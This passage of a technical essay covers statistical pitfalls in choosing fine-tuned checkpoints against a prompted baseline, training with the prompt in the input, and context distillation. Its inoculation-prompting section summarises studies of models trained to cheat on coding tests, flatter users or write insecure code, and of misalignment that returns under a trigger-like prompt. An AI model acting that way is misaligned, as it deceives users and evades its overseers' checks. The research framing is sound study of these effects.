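The gains of real checkpoints are not independent. All twenty are differences from the same baseline score, so if the prompted model scored low by chance on these 500 questions, every gain is too high. Consecutive checkpoints also have similar weights and tend to make the same mistakes.

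*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the error in each measured gain into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to each one. Picking the highest score inflates the measured gain only through the individual part. If half the variance is shared, the best of twenty equally good checkpoints shows an average gain of 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 if none is shared. If any two checkpoints disagree on only 2% of questions, the average gain is 0.8 points. Hu and Tang studied rewritten prompts, not checkpoints, and found that the individual part made up 44–60% of the variance. That share is probably smaller for checkpoints from one run.

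Correlation makes the best checkpoint's score less misleading, but it also makes agreement among the checkpoints weaker evidence of a real improvement. In the example with 2% disagreement, the shared error has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so one unlucky baseline score could easily make all twenty checkpoints appear to beat the prompted model.

The baseline score can also be too high if it is measured on the questions used in the prompt search, because p\* was chosen partly for how well it suited those questions. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, with only 16 validation questions on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type. GEPA's validation score showed an improvement of 38.8 points, but the improvement on 600 other questions was 19.2. With 256 validation questions, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. An inflated baseline leads the company to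 reject checkpoints that are better than the prompted model, so prompt search and checkpoint selection should use different questions.

Random sampling of answers adds more noise. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, the live model's decisions matched its recorded ones only 72.7% of the time when it was run again on the same 150 prompts. If every changed decision also changed whether the answer was correct, comparing this model with itself on 500 questions would have a standard error of 2.3 points. A developer can reduce this noise by averaging several attempts at each question.

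### Choosing among checkpoints in practice

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the apparent gain from picking the best checkpoint remains on new questions. They took 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on maths problems, with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints each. Within a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. It was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it and 0.05 points better on the other half.

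A separate validation set didn't change this much. In 60 of the maths runs, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on about 310 validation questions beat keeping the last one by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In twelve new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, the gain was 0.09 points, and that interval also included zero. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 and 0.96 points worse than keeping the last one.

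Checkpoint selection might matter more in reinforcement learning, because training is less stable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, trained three models of up to a billion parameters on GSM8K and saved ten checkpoints per run. On four harder maths benchmarks, the checkpoint with the best validation reward beat the last checkpoint in six of twelve comparisons and lost in the other six. This may be partly because the validation questions were easier than the benchmark questions. The paper proposes judging checkpoints by their training rewards on the questions where the model was least certain. This did better in several cases, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

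Neither group included checkpoint 0, the untrained model with its best prompt, among the candidates, so these results don't show how well comparing against it works. But they do suggest that when a run looks healthy, the company could test only the last checkpoint against checkpoint 0. It would lose little by ignoring the other nineteen, and testing a single candidate avoids the bias from picking the best of twenty.

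### Requiring a margin

The company could also require a checkpoint to beat the prompted baseline by some margin. The table shows the effect of different margins with 500 questions and 10% disagreement. The third column is calculated as if the twenty gains were independent.

| Required gain | One equally good checkpoint passes | At least one of twenty equally good ones passes | One that is 2 points better passes | One that is 4 points better passes |
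|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1.4 points | 16% | 97% | 66% | 97% |
| 2.3 points | 5% | 64% | 41% | 88% |
| 4.0 points | 0.25% | 5% | 8% | 51% |

A margin of 2.3 points is right for a single candidate at the usual 5% significance level. With twenty candidates, the margin has to be 4.0 points, and the company would then reject nearly every checkpoint that was truly 2 points better.

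*PACE* (2026) offers a test that lets the developer look at the results after every question. In Hu and Tang's description, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the new model at each disagreement. The stake grows by half if the new model wins and halves if it loses. The developer accepts the new model if the stake ever reaches 20, as it would after eight wins in a row. If the new model is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty. But the stake tends to grow only if the new model wins more than about 63% of disagreements, so the test will usually miss a small, steady improvement. Checkpoint 12 won 32 disagreements and lost 18, which would leave the stake at about 1.6.

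The limit of one in twenty applies to each candidate separately, as *PACE* acknowledges, so the expected number of false acceptances grows with the number of candidates.

Strict rules for accepting changes can do more harm than good. Hu and Tang ran loops in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. Their pre-registered study compared a simple rule, which kept any rewrite that scored better on a reused selection set, with several stricter ones. A standard significance test at the 5% level lost 7.4 points of real improvement on TREC with one model and 12.3 with another. Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half scored 1.6 points lower than the simple rule on average, a difference that could be chance. A strict rule is probably less harmful in checkpoint selection, because training continues from the latest weights even if the developer rejects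 them, whereas a loop that rejects a good rewrite has to go back to the old instructions.

### Reusing the selection set

A company that trains repeatedly will reuse the same 500 questions. Blum and Hardt show how misleading such reuse can be in a machine learning competition, where contestants submit predictions and see their scores. Their simulated contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that happen to score above average, and combines them by majority vote. The combination scores well on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard but does no better than random guessing on 8,000 others.

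Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the old one. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so contestants learn very little about the hidden data. This limits how many different sequences of submissions the feedback could lead to, so the bound from the start of this section can cover all of them. The theorem assumes that questions are independent, that marks are bounded, and that contestants learn about the hidden data only through the Ladder. It allows them to choose their submissions in any way.

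That generality makes the bound much looser. With 500 questions and 21 submissions, the theorem guarantees the reported best score only to within about 39 points, even with the best choice of $\eta$, compared with 8 points for the simple bound. Matching those 8 points would take about 50,000 questions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of accounts using the same hidden data. Several engineers who each keep their own best score on the same selection set are in the same position as a contestant with several accounts.

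For practical use, Blum and Hardt suggest a version with no fixed step, which requires a new submission to win by one standard error of the paired difference, the 1.4-point margin in the table. They call this version primarily heuristic.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training average. If they are far apart, the developer sees the held-out average with random noise added, which uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Their theorem also assumes independent draws and bounded scores, and its guarantee lasts until the budget runs out. Fine-tuned models usually do better on their training questions than on new ones, so almost every checkpoint could use up a unit. The constants in the proof are far too large for this purpose. Guaranteeing estimates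 accurate to within 8 points for 21 queries, with a budget of one, would take about 1.8 million held-out questions.

These theorems can't certify a comparison on 500 questions, but they explain why it is safer for a developer to check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one than to study every score to the second decimal. The developer learns much less about the selection set that way.

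### Using fresh questions

The most reliable remedy is to score the chosen model and the prompted original again, on questions that were not used to choose the model. This removes the selection bias whatever the developer did beforehand, but noise remains. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection questions, the reported improvement had a typical error of 15.5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions.

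The company can use these questions as a fresh test only once. If it changes the training after a disappointing result, it has used the test set as a second selection set.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get more information from a limited pool of fresh questions by freezing a shortlist of candidates and splitting the pool many times. In each split, they use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted mixture. Averaging over the splits gives an estimate with a confidence interval. Their theorems require the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so they don't directly cover a rule that picks the top scorer. In their main experiments, a candidate scoring 66% gets only about 4% more weight than one scoring 62%. The estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, but a company that will deploy one checkpoint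 needs to know that checkpoint's score.

### Safe policy improvement

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the same problem before it arose with language models. They had a policy in use, such as a rule for choosing advertisements, and wanted to replace it only if the new one was very unlikely to be worse.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a fifth of their data to find a candidate policy and the other four fifths for a single safety test. The user picks a minimum performance and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test data. It returns the candidate if the bound is above the minimum and otherwise returns "No Solution Found", which corresponds to going back to checkpoint 0. The probability of returning a policy that performs below the minimum is at most $\delta$.

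The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't change over time and that returns are bounded. The strictest version makes no other assumptions. Two other versions make extra approximations and need less data. On a standard problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the strictest version found an improvement with 900 recorded attempts but never changed the policy with 50. Observed error rates were below 0.6%, although the setting allowed 5%.

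Thomas and colleagues had to estimate the new policy's performance by reweighting the old policy's recorded attempts. Such estimates are noisy, and a developer who can run the new model doesn't need them. The company would choose one checkpoint using its selection set, test it against the prompted original on 500 new questions, and accept it if it scored at least 2.3 points higher. Without the separate test, the checkpoint would have needed to gain at least 4.0 points.

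The guarantee covers one round. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With $\delta$ = 5%, the chance over ten rounds could therefore be as high as 50%.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method that keeps the old policy's behavior where data are scarce. If the data contain fewer than a set number of examples of an action in a given state, the new policy copies the old policy's probability of taking that action there. It can change its other probabilities to improve on the old policy. The paper proves that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one, assuming a finite number of states and access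 to the old policy itself. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) deals with cases where the old policy has to be estimated from data.

A developer who has the original weights and p\* has the old policy exactly. But the algorithm is hard to apply to a language model, because the number of examples it needs per action grows in proportion to the number of states, and each different text so far is a state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. The algorithm would therefore copy the prompted model almost everywhere.

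Choosing between the models still works for broad types of question. The company could use the trained model for simple lookups, if it has plenty of evidence on those, and keep the prompted original for queries that join several tables. A LoRA adapter makes this easy because the company can switch it on or off. But each type needs its own comparison, and with 100 questions of one type the standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.2 points.

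### What the fallback is worth

Going back to the prompted model is most useful when training has gone badly wrong, since a modest selection set is enough to detect a large drop. Such a set would easily have detected the damage from Soylu and colleagues' second round of fine-tuning, which lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 31 points. *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports an accuracy figure of 5.6% for a model trained on raw technical text and 94.4% for the untrained model. The two figures add up to 100%, as do the paper's figures for relevance, so they look like shares of head-to-head verdicts rather than separate scores, but the trained model is too poor to deploy either way.

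When the fallback is triggered, though, the company gets back a system it already had. It learns that this run, with these settings, found nothing better. The cause might be a bad learning rate, poor training data or a model that is already near its limit, and the score is 62% in each case. An evaluator who reports that score should also report that it came from the fallback, or readers may think that fine-tuning improved the model.

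*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested validation in prompt search by comparing accepting every new prompt with validating between one and five candidates at each step, on a logic task called Web of Lies. Most of the improvement seemed to come from having more chances to find a good prompt, rather than from blocking bad changes. This was one task and one configuration, and other experiments in the paper often showed no benefit from validation.

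The check also detects declines only in what it measures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares defences against fine-tuning that makes models more harmful. Without a defence, fine-tuning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy from 17% to 63%, but also raised its harmfulness score from 0.35 to 0.64. A check on accuracy alone would have accepted this model.

A developer can add further conditions, such as a limit on harmful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) does this with the approach of Thomas and colleagues. The method trains a candidate on one part of the data, uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on unsafe behaviour, and returns no model if the bound is too high. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes such guarantees as conservative, in exchange for protection against the worst outcomes.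 Every extra condition needs its own test data, and untested abilities remain unprotected.

Another option is to use both models. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model receives that answer along with the question and an instruction to return the answer unchanged unless it finds a concrete error or a broken requirement. If the fine-tuned model runs out of space before finishing, or the combined text is too long, the original model answers alone. On one benchmark, this fallback was used for 376 of 10,080 responses. The drawback is that nearly every question requires running two models.

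## Experiments on training with the elicitation prompt in the input

Comparing each trained model with the prompted original lets the company with the SQL task reject bad training runs, but it doesn't produce good ones. Training with p\* in the input might. With p\* in front of every question, in training and in use, the company takes the loss only on the query that follows. For questions $x_i$ with correct queries $y_i$, the loss is

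$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid p^*, x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of query $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The sum skips the tokens of p\* and of the question, so the model learns to use the prompt without learning to write it.

### What the prompt leaves to learn

A model gives every candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus one. Suppose p\* mentions that the database stores dates as text, so the model gives the correct token, which starts the date conversion, a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.10 under the default prompt. The gradient's magnitude is then 0.05 with p\* and 0.90 with the default prompt.

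Under p\*, then, the model learns little about the date rule from the training examples. It mostly learns facts that the prompt leaves out, perhaps that the company marks active customers with status code 3. Under the default prompt, it has to learn both from the same examples, which could matter if the company has only a few hundred.

If the prompt already produces all of the target behaviour, there is nothing left to teach:

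$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, p^*)}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x, p^*)\right] = 0$$

A model that trains on its own unfiltered answers, under the prompt that produced them, does not change on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and raising some must lower others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had to work around this in *Conditional misalignment* when they trained models on the models' own answers. They removed every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the remaining text would differ a little from what the model normally wrote.

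The company would do better to throw out the wrong queries. Questions the prompted model always gets right would still contribute nothing on average, and questions it sometimes gets right would push it towards the correct answers.

Queries written by people also contain people's habits of naming and layout. The tokens that reflect these habits can have large gradients however good the prompt is, so p\* offers no obvious protection against the kind of damage Xie and colleagues saw when they trained a capable model on someone else's solutions.

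### How many examples a prompt is worth

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compared two ways of training RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters that fills in missing words. The first added a new output layer, called a head, that chose between the possible answers. The second turned each question into a sentence with a blank, which the model filled in with "yes" or "no". Le Scao and Rush trained both versions on anything from ten examples to the full data set, 1,892 runs in all, and measured how much more data the version with the head needed to reach the same accuracy.

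The prompt was worth about 3,500 training examples on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth minus 424 examples, meaning that training with the head took fewer examples than training with the prompt. MNLI has more than 390,000 training examples, so even the largest saving matters only when training data is scarce.

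Le Scao and Rush also replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names, which forced the model to learn what the answers meant. On MNLI, this version still needed about 3,350 fewer training examples than the head to perform equally well. They credit the wording around the blank, but the head was also a new layer trained from scratch. A modern chat model needs no such layer, with or without a good prompt, so these numbers probably overstate how many examples p\* would save today. The choice among several sensible prompts usually mattered less than the random seed.

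Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, found a larger reduction in the number of training examples needed, using an artificial puzzle. A string of characters goes through five translation steps. Each step shifts the characters along by one and then replaces them in pairs, using a phrasebook. The researchers first taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to follow phrasebooks given in its input. They then trained it on one fixed set of phrasebooks, with some of the relevant rules in the input, and tested it with no rules at all. It needed about a tenth as many examples as a model trained without the rules. The benefit disappeared if the rules were wrong, or if the model hadn't first learned to follow phrasebooks. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified version of the puzzle, the gap in examples needed grows exponentially with the number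 of steps.

Dropping a random 20% of the rules during training was enough for the model to score perfectly without the phrasebook. But the model learned a rule only if leaving it out raised the training loss, so rules that were always in the input never got into the weights. The date rule in p\* is always in the input, so the company's model would still need to read it there, which is fine as long as p\* stays in the input.

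On a more practical task, *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) reports that better prompting alone raised the share of chemically valid outputs from 15.7% to 50.6%. Fine-tuning raised it further, by an amount that depended on the prompt, and each method helped less when the other was already applied. That fits the gradient calculation, since the prompt and the training data supply some of the same information.

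### Effects on other tasks

Two training prompts can lead to the same score on the trained task but different scores on other tasks. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and then on a second, using either the original instruction for the second task or one of 20 paraphrases. Scores on the second task were nearly the same for all 21 versions, but scores on the first task, and on tasks the models had never trained on, varied widely. For one Llama 2 model, two similar paraphrases of the instruction to summarize an Amazon review led to scores on the first task 65% below and 91% above the score with the original instruction.

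The best predictor of these side effects was the loss on the correct answers before training. Prompts with a lower starting loss led to less forgetting and better results on new tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that such a prompt already contains more of the task's logic, so the weights have to change less. They also found that, with these prompts, the new task's gradients were closer in direction to those for other tasks.

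One method is to write about 20 paraphrases of the prompt and train with the one that has the lowest loss. In tests with two models and two ways of adding adapters, this raised average performance over a sequence of tasks by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Training with the highest-loss paraphrase instead lowered it by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

This is a reason to train under p\* even if the SQL score would be the same. But the company chose p\* for its score, and a prompt's loss before training predicted the side effects better than its score did. If several prompts score about equally, the company could compute the loss on its correct queries under each, which requires no training, and then train with the prompt that has the lowest loss.

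### Chess moves in two formats

Shi and colleagues varied only the wording. A 2024 chess experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo also varied the format, and some of the differences remained after fine-tuning.

The researchers took positions from recorded chess games and asked the model for the next move. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard notation. In the others, the moves alternated between the user's messages and the model's, as if the two were playing. The researchers counted illegal moves and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to measure how much each legal move worsened the player's position.

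Before training, small changes in the single-block prompts had large and unpredictable effects. Asking for play at a particular rating hardly mattered. Repeating the task after the game record helped a lot, but adding examples of correctly written moves made results worse. Among the prompts that nearly always produced a readable move, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%.

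The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately under each prompt, using best-of-N training, in which the model proposes several moves and trains on the best. This removed most of the variation within the single-block group, but the gap between the two groups remained. The illegal-move rates formed two clear clusters, one for each format, though the clusters were less clear in move quality.

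The five models tuned on single-block prompts also tended to choose the same moves. The models tuned on alternating messages agreed with them less often than the untrained single-block models did, so the two formats still led to different moves after training.

None of the tuned chat models matched GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting. Given a game record with a header from an imaginary world championship match, it made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. The chat model may not have been able to do as well, because the two models have different weights and the chat training may have damaged the skill. The best chat prompts also produced moves about as good as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's.

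The researchers concluded that a fine-tuned score is very weak evidence of what many independent people, each trying their own prompts and training runs, could get out of a model. Critics thought this went too far. One said the write-up's title oversold the result, because the researchers might not have trained enough. He thought an odd format might need many more examples. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation, so the effect might be specific to this model and this game. He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very weak LoRA adapter, and asked what full fine-tuning would do, which outsiders could not test.

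A second critic agreed about the title and attributed the result to the general difficulty of fine-tuning well. He thought no single run gives an upper bound on a model's ability, but that trying very hard at fine-tuning may still bring out more than trying very hard at prompting. This seems right and is compatible with the experiment. An evaluator who tries hard would also try other formats, and the chess results suggest doing that before refining the wording. Training removed most of the difference that wording made anyway.

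#### Sentiment labels

A follow-up by the same lead researcher had GPT-4o-mini tell positive tweets from negative ones, a task it could certainly do. The prompt asked only for an "evaluation" of the text, so the model had to learn from 256 labelled tweets what kind of evaluation to give. Four versions of the data used different labels for positive and negative tweets, respectively: 1 and 0; the words "positive" and "negative"; 0 and 1; and "Horizontal" and "Vertical".

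All four versions worked on new tweets and on tweets and instructions translated into French. When the researcher then asked for the opposite of the model's evaluation, only the two natural labellings (1 and 0, or the plain words) produced any checkpoint that could give it. A selection set of ordinary English tweets would not have revealed this difference.

The data set was small and uniform, and the model could answer with only one token, so it had no room to reason. The researcher acknowledged these limits. After five months of work, they had found neither a reliable way to search for good formats nor a published capability evaluation whose result a better format would overturn.

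### Training under one prompt and testing under another

A company that trains a model under p\* has to keep using p\* afterwards. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, measured what happens when the prompt changes after training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K maths problems under each of five prompt templates, then tested each model under all five. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned models.

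| Template at test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned under the same template | Worst result after fine-tuning under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15.3 | 33.0 | 6.1 |
| Alpaca, text | 9.1 | 34.0 | 20.8 |
| Plain chat | 20.3 | 33.4 | 15.6 |
| Alpaca, chat | 20.6 | 33.1 | 24.7 |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.5 | 33.5 | 21.8 |

Alpaca is a standard instruction format from an earlier model. The text templates omit the markers that Llama's chat format puts around a user's message.

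With this much data, a better starting prompt did not improve task scores after training when the training and test templates matched. Scores ranged over 14 points before training but only one point after. The safety template went from the worst score to the second best. Every matched model beat the best untrained score by more than 12 points.

Three of the 20 mismatched pairs did worse than the untrained model under the same test template. The lowest score, 6.1%, came from training with Alpaca's text template and testing with plain text, a change most people would think trivial. Other mismatches did little harm; for example, a model trained with the safety prompt still scored 31.6% under the plain chat template.

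Lyu and colleagues were mainly interested in safety, and using different prompts for training and testing helped preserve it. Without fine-tuning, the model with the safety prompt complied with none of their 400 harmful requests. After maths training with the safety prompt in the input, it gave fully harmful answers to 18% of them. When it was trained with the plain chat template and the safety prompt was added only at test time, the figure was 1%, and the maths score was 30.0%. They recommend this approach for models that will serve the public, although it lowered accuracy here by about three points.

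The company's prompt may therefore lose its other effects after training. If p\* also tells the model to refuse queries that would delete data, and no training example involves a refusal, the trained model may write correct SQL but ignore that instruction. The selection set would therefore need to include some requests to delete data.

PAFT, the random-prompt method of Wei and colleagues, used about 400 training prompts. They trained one of their comparison models only with the prompt that had the highest accuracy on the training set, which is close to training under p\*. But they scored all the models on 50 prompts that none had seen in training. The company can therefore learn from the results which model performs best when users write their own instructions, but not which would perform best with p\*. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) likewise trains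 each model under one instruction and tests it only on paraphrases.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses a model's dependence on its training prompt. Researchers add an instruction to show an unwanted behaviour to the training input, then remove it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, it learned to write in both Spanish and capitals. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered unrelated questions in English, but still often in capitals.

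Their explanation, which matches the date example, is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak it everywhere. But the instruction has to describe the behaviour. Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general. An instruction that mentioned the errors in the code largely prevented this, while a very similar one that left them out did not.

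A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stronger instructions work better. Its training data taught models to cheat on coding tests, flatter users, write abusive replies or rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In general, the more an instruction produced the behaviour before training, the less the model showed that behaviour after training, when the instruction was removed. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the model had no instruction training, and none of the prompts made it cheat before it was trained on the cheating data.

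The company chose p\* because it produces the wanted behaviour most strongly. If skills follow the same rule, p\* is among the worst prompts to train under for a model that people will use without it. It is unclear whether they do, because the experiments in both papers suppressed habits and biases, and a habit may be easier than a skill to confine to one prompt. The model that Lyu and colleagues trained with the safety prompt lost only about two points against its matched comparison model when the prompt was removed.

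Inoculated behaviour can return in full when the training instruction is back in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Other models were trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine runs out of ten, they almost never gave this answer without the instruction. With it, they gave it nearly every time. With a different instruction, "When roleplaying, be funny!", they gave it up to 90% of the time in some runs and never in others.

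These models appeared safer than the ordinary one when tested without the training prompt, but they were much worse under the right prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which puts an invented word in the training prompts, reports a milder version of this problem. Cues that resembled those prompts raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. Even prompts that negated the original instruction often raised it.

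Training a model on its own answers (on-policy training) weakens the link between the training prompt and misaligned behavior but doesn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them, and then asked it unrelated questions. With the training prompt still in place, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Harmless variations on the prompt no longer triggered misaligned answers in the model trained on its own answers. On-policy training had a similar effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 but not on Qwen3-32B.

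An evaluator who tests a model without its training prompt is measuring a different system, since $S(\hat\theta, p_0)$ can be close to zero while $S(\hat\theta, p^*)$ is close to 100%. An evaluator who trains a model under $p^*$ and then runs it in a harness that drops the system message could badly underestimate the model. The same applies to a model that somebody else trained under an unknown prompt, because the evaluator can only guess at the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a rough guess is sometimes good enough.

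### The direct test

The company wants to know whether training under p\* beats training under its default prompt, and whether either beats the original model with p\*. The direct test would train both models on the same data with the same amount of compute, score each under its own training prompt, and compare them with the original model under p\*. None of the experiments above does all of this.

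Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing this, with an untrained baseline, matched templates, and the same data and training settings throughout. If we treat the best of their five templates as p\*, the baseline scored 20.6%, training under p\* scored 33.1%, and training under the other four templates scored between 33.0% and 34.0%. On this evidence, training beats the untrained baseline and the choice of training prompt doesn't matter. But these were stock templates, and nobody had searched for a good one. Ordinary training also easily beat the best of them, so the run didn't need a better starting point.

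The harder case is a task where a searched prompt beats ordinary fine-tuning, as OPRO's prompt did on the same maths problems with a newer model. Training with p\* in the input then starts above the level that ordinary fine-tuning reaches. Bo and colleagues found that poor training prompts can leave a model performing worse than prompting. This suggests that the choice of prompt would matter more in such a case, though it doesn't show what the best prompt would achieve.

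The company could run the test itself. It should repeat both runs with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, because the gradient argument predicts the largest advantage for p\* when examples are few, and Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage may vanish when there are many. It should also choose the learning rate separately for each prompt. Lyu and colleagues tuned theirs on the plain chat template and used it for all five prompts, which could have worsened the results for the others. The company will also need a large test set. If the two trained models disagree on 20% of questions, a two-point gap reaches two standard errors only with about 2,000 questions, before allowing for variation between training runs.

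## Context distillation: training a model to act as if prompted

*Context distillation*, the second of the three ways to start from p\*, trains the prompt's effect into the model's weights so that the model no longer needs the prompt. A copy of the model, the *student*, receives only the question and learns to imitate the *teacher*, which also receives p\*. If this works, the SQL company can drop a page of instructions from every request and use the student as the starting point for further training.

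### The objective

The teacher is the prompted original, $\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid p^*, x)$, and its weights stay fixed. The student, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, starts from the same weights but never receives the prompt. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two. Because the order of the distributions matters, there are two versions:

$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p^*, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

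$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p^*, x)\big)$$

Nobody can add up every possible response, but the divergence between two distributions over responses breaks down token by token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

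The first distribution in the KL divergence generates the responses. With forward KL, the teacher generates an SQL query, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With reverse KL, the student generates the query, and the target is the teacher's next-token probabilities given p\*, the question and the student's text so far. Neither version needs a correct answer, so the company could train on its users' questions without having anyone write the SQL.

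In practice, the choice of whose responses to train on is separate from the choice of divergence. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) defines off-policy distillation as training on the teacher's responses and on-policy distillation as training on the student's, and allows either to use forward KL, reverse KL or another divergence.

Early context distillation was off-policy. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trace the method to Askell and colleagues (2021) and to Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), and describe both as training on teacher-written data with forward KL. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, did the same with a LoRA adapter, sometimes in as little as five minutes. They distilled prompts containing worked examples into a Llama 3 model, and the unprompted student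 came within 1.4 percentage points of the prompted original on all six benchmarks. Stopping training early gave a "half-baked" model, in which the prompt's effect was weaker.

### The errors each version makes

In off-policy training, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. Suppose 1% of the student's tokens are mistakes the teacher would never make. About a third of its 40-token queries will contain at least one, and after the first mistake the student is continuing text unlike any it trained on. Training on the student's own responses avoids this, because the teacher's probabilities can also be computed for the text after a mistake.

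The direction of the KL matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose that the teacher answers a question with a join 49% of the time, with an equally correct subquery 49% of the time, and with a broken mixture of the two 2% of the time. Two imperfect students are:

| Student | Join | Subquery | Broken | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
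| Concentrated | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both of the teacher's methods, even though 40% of its queries fail. Reverse KL is lower for the student that almost always writes a join and is right 98% of the time. This second student is better for a company that shows its users one query. It could be worse for an evaluator who samples hundreds of attempts, because a student that has dropped one of the teacher's methods may fail on questions where only that method works.

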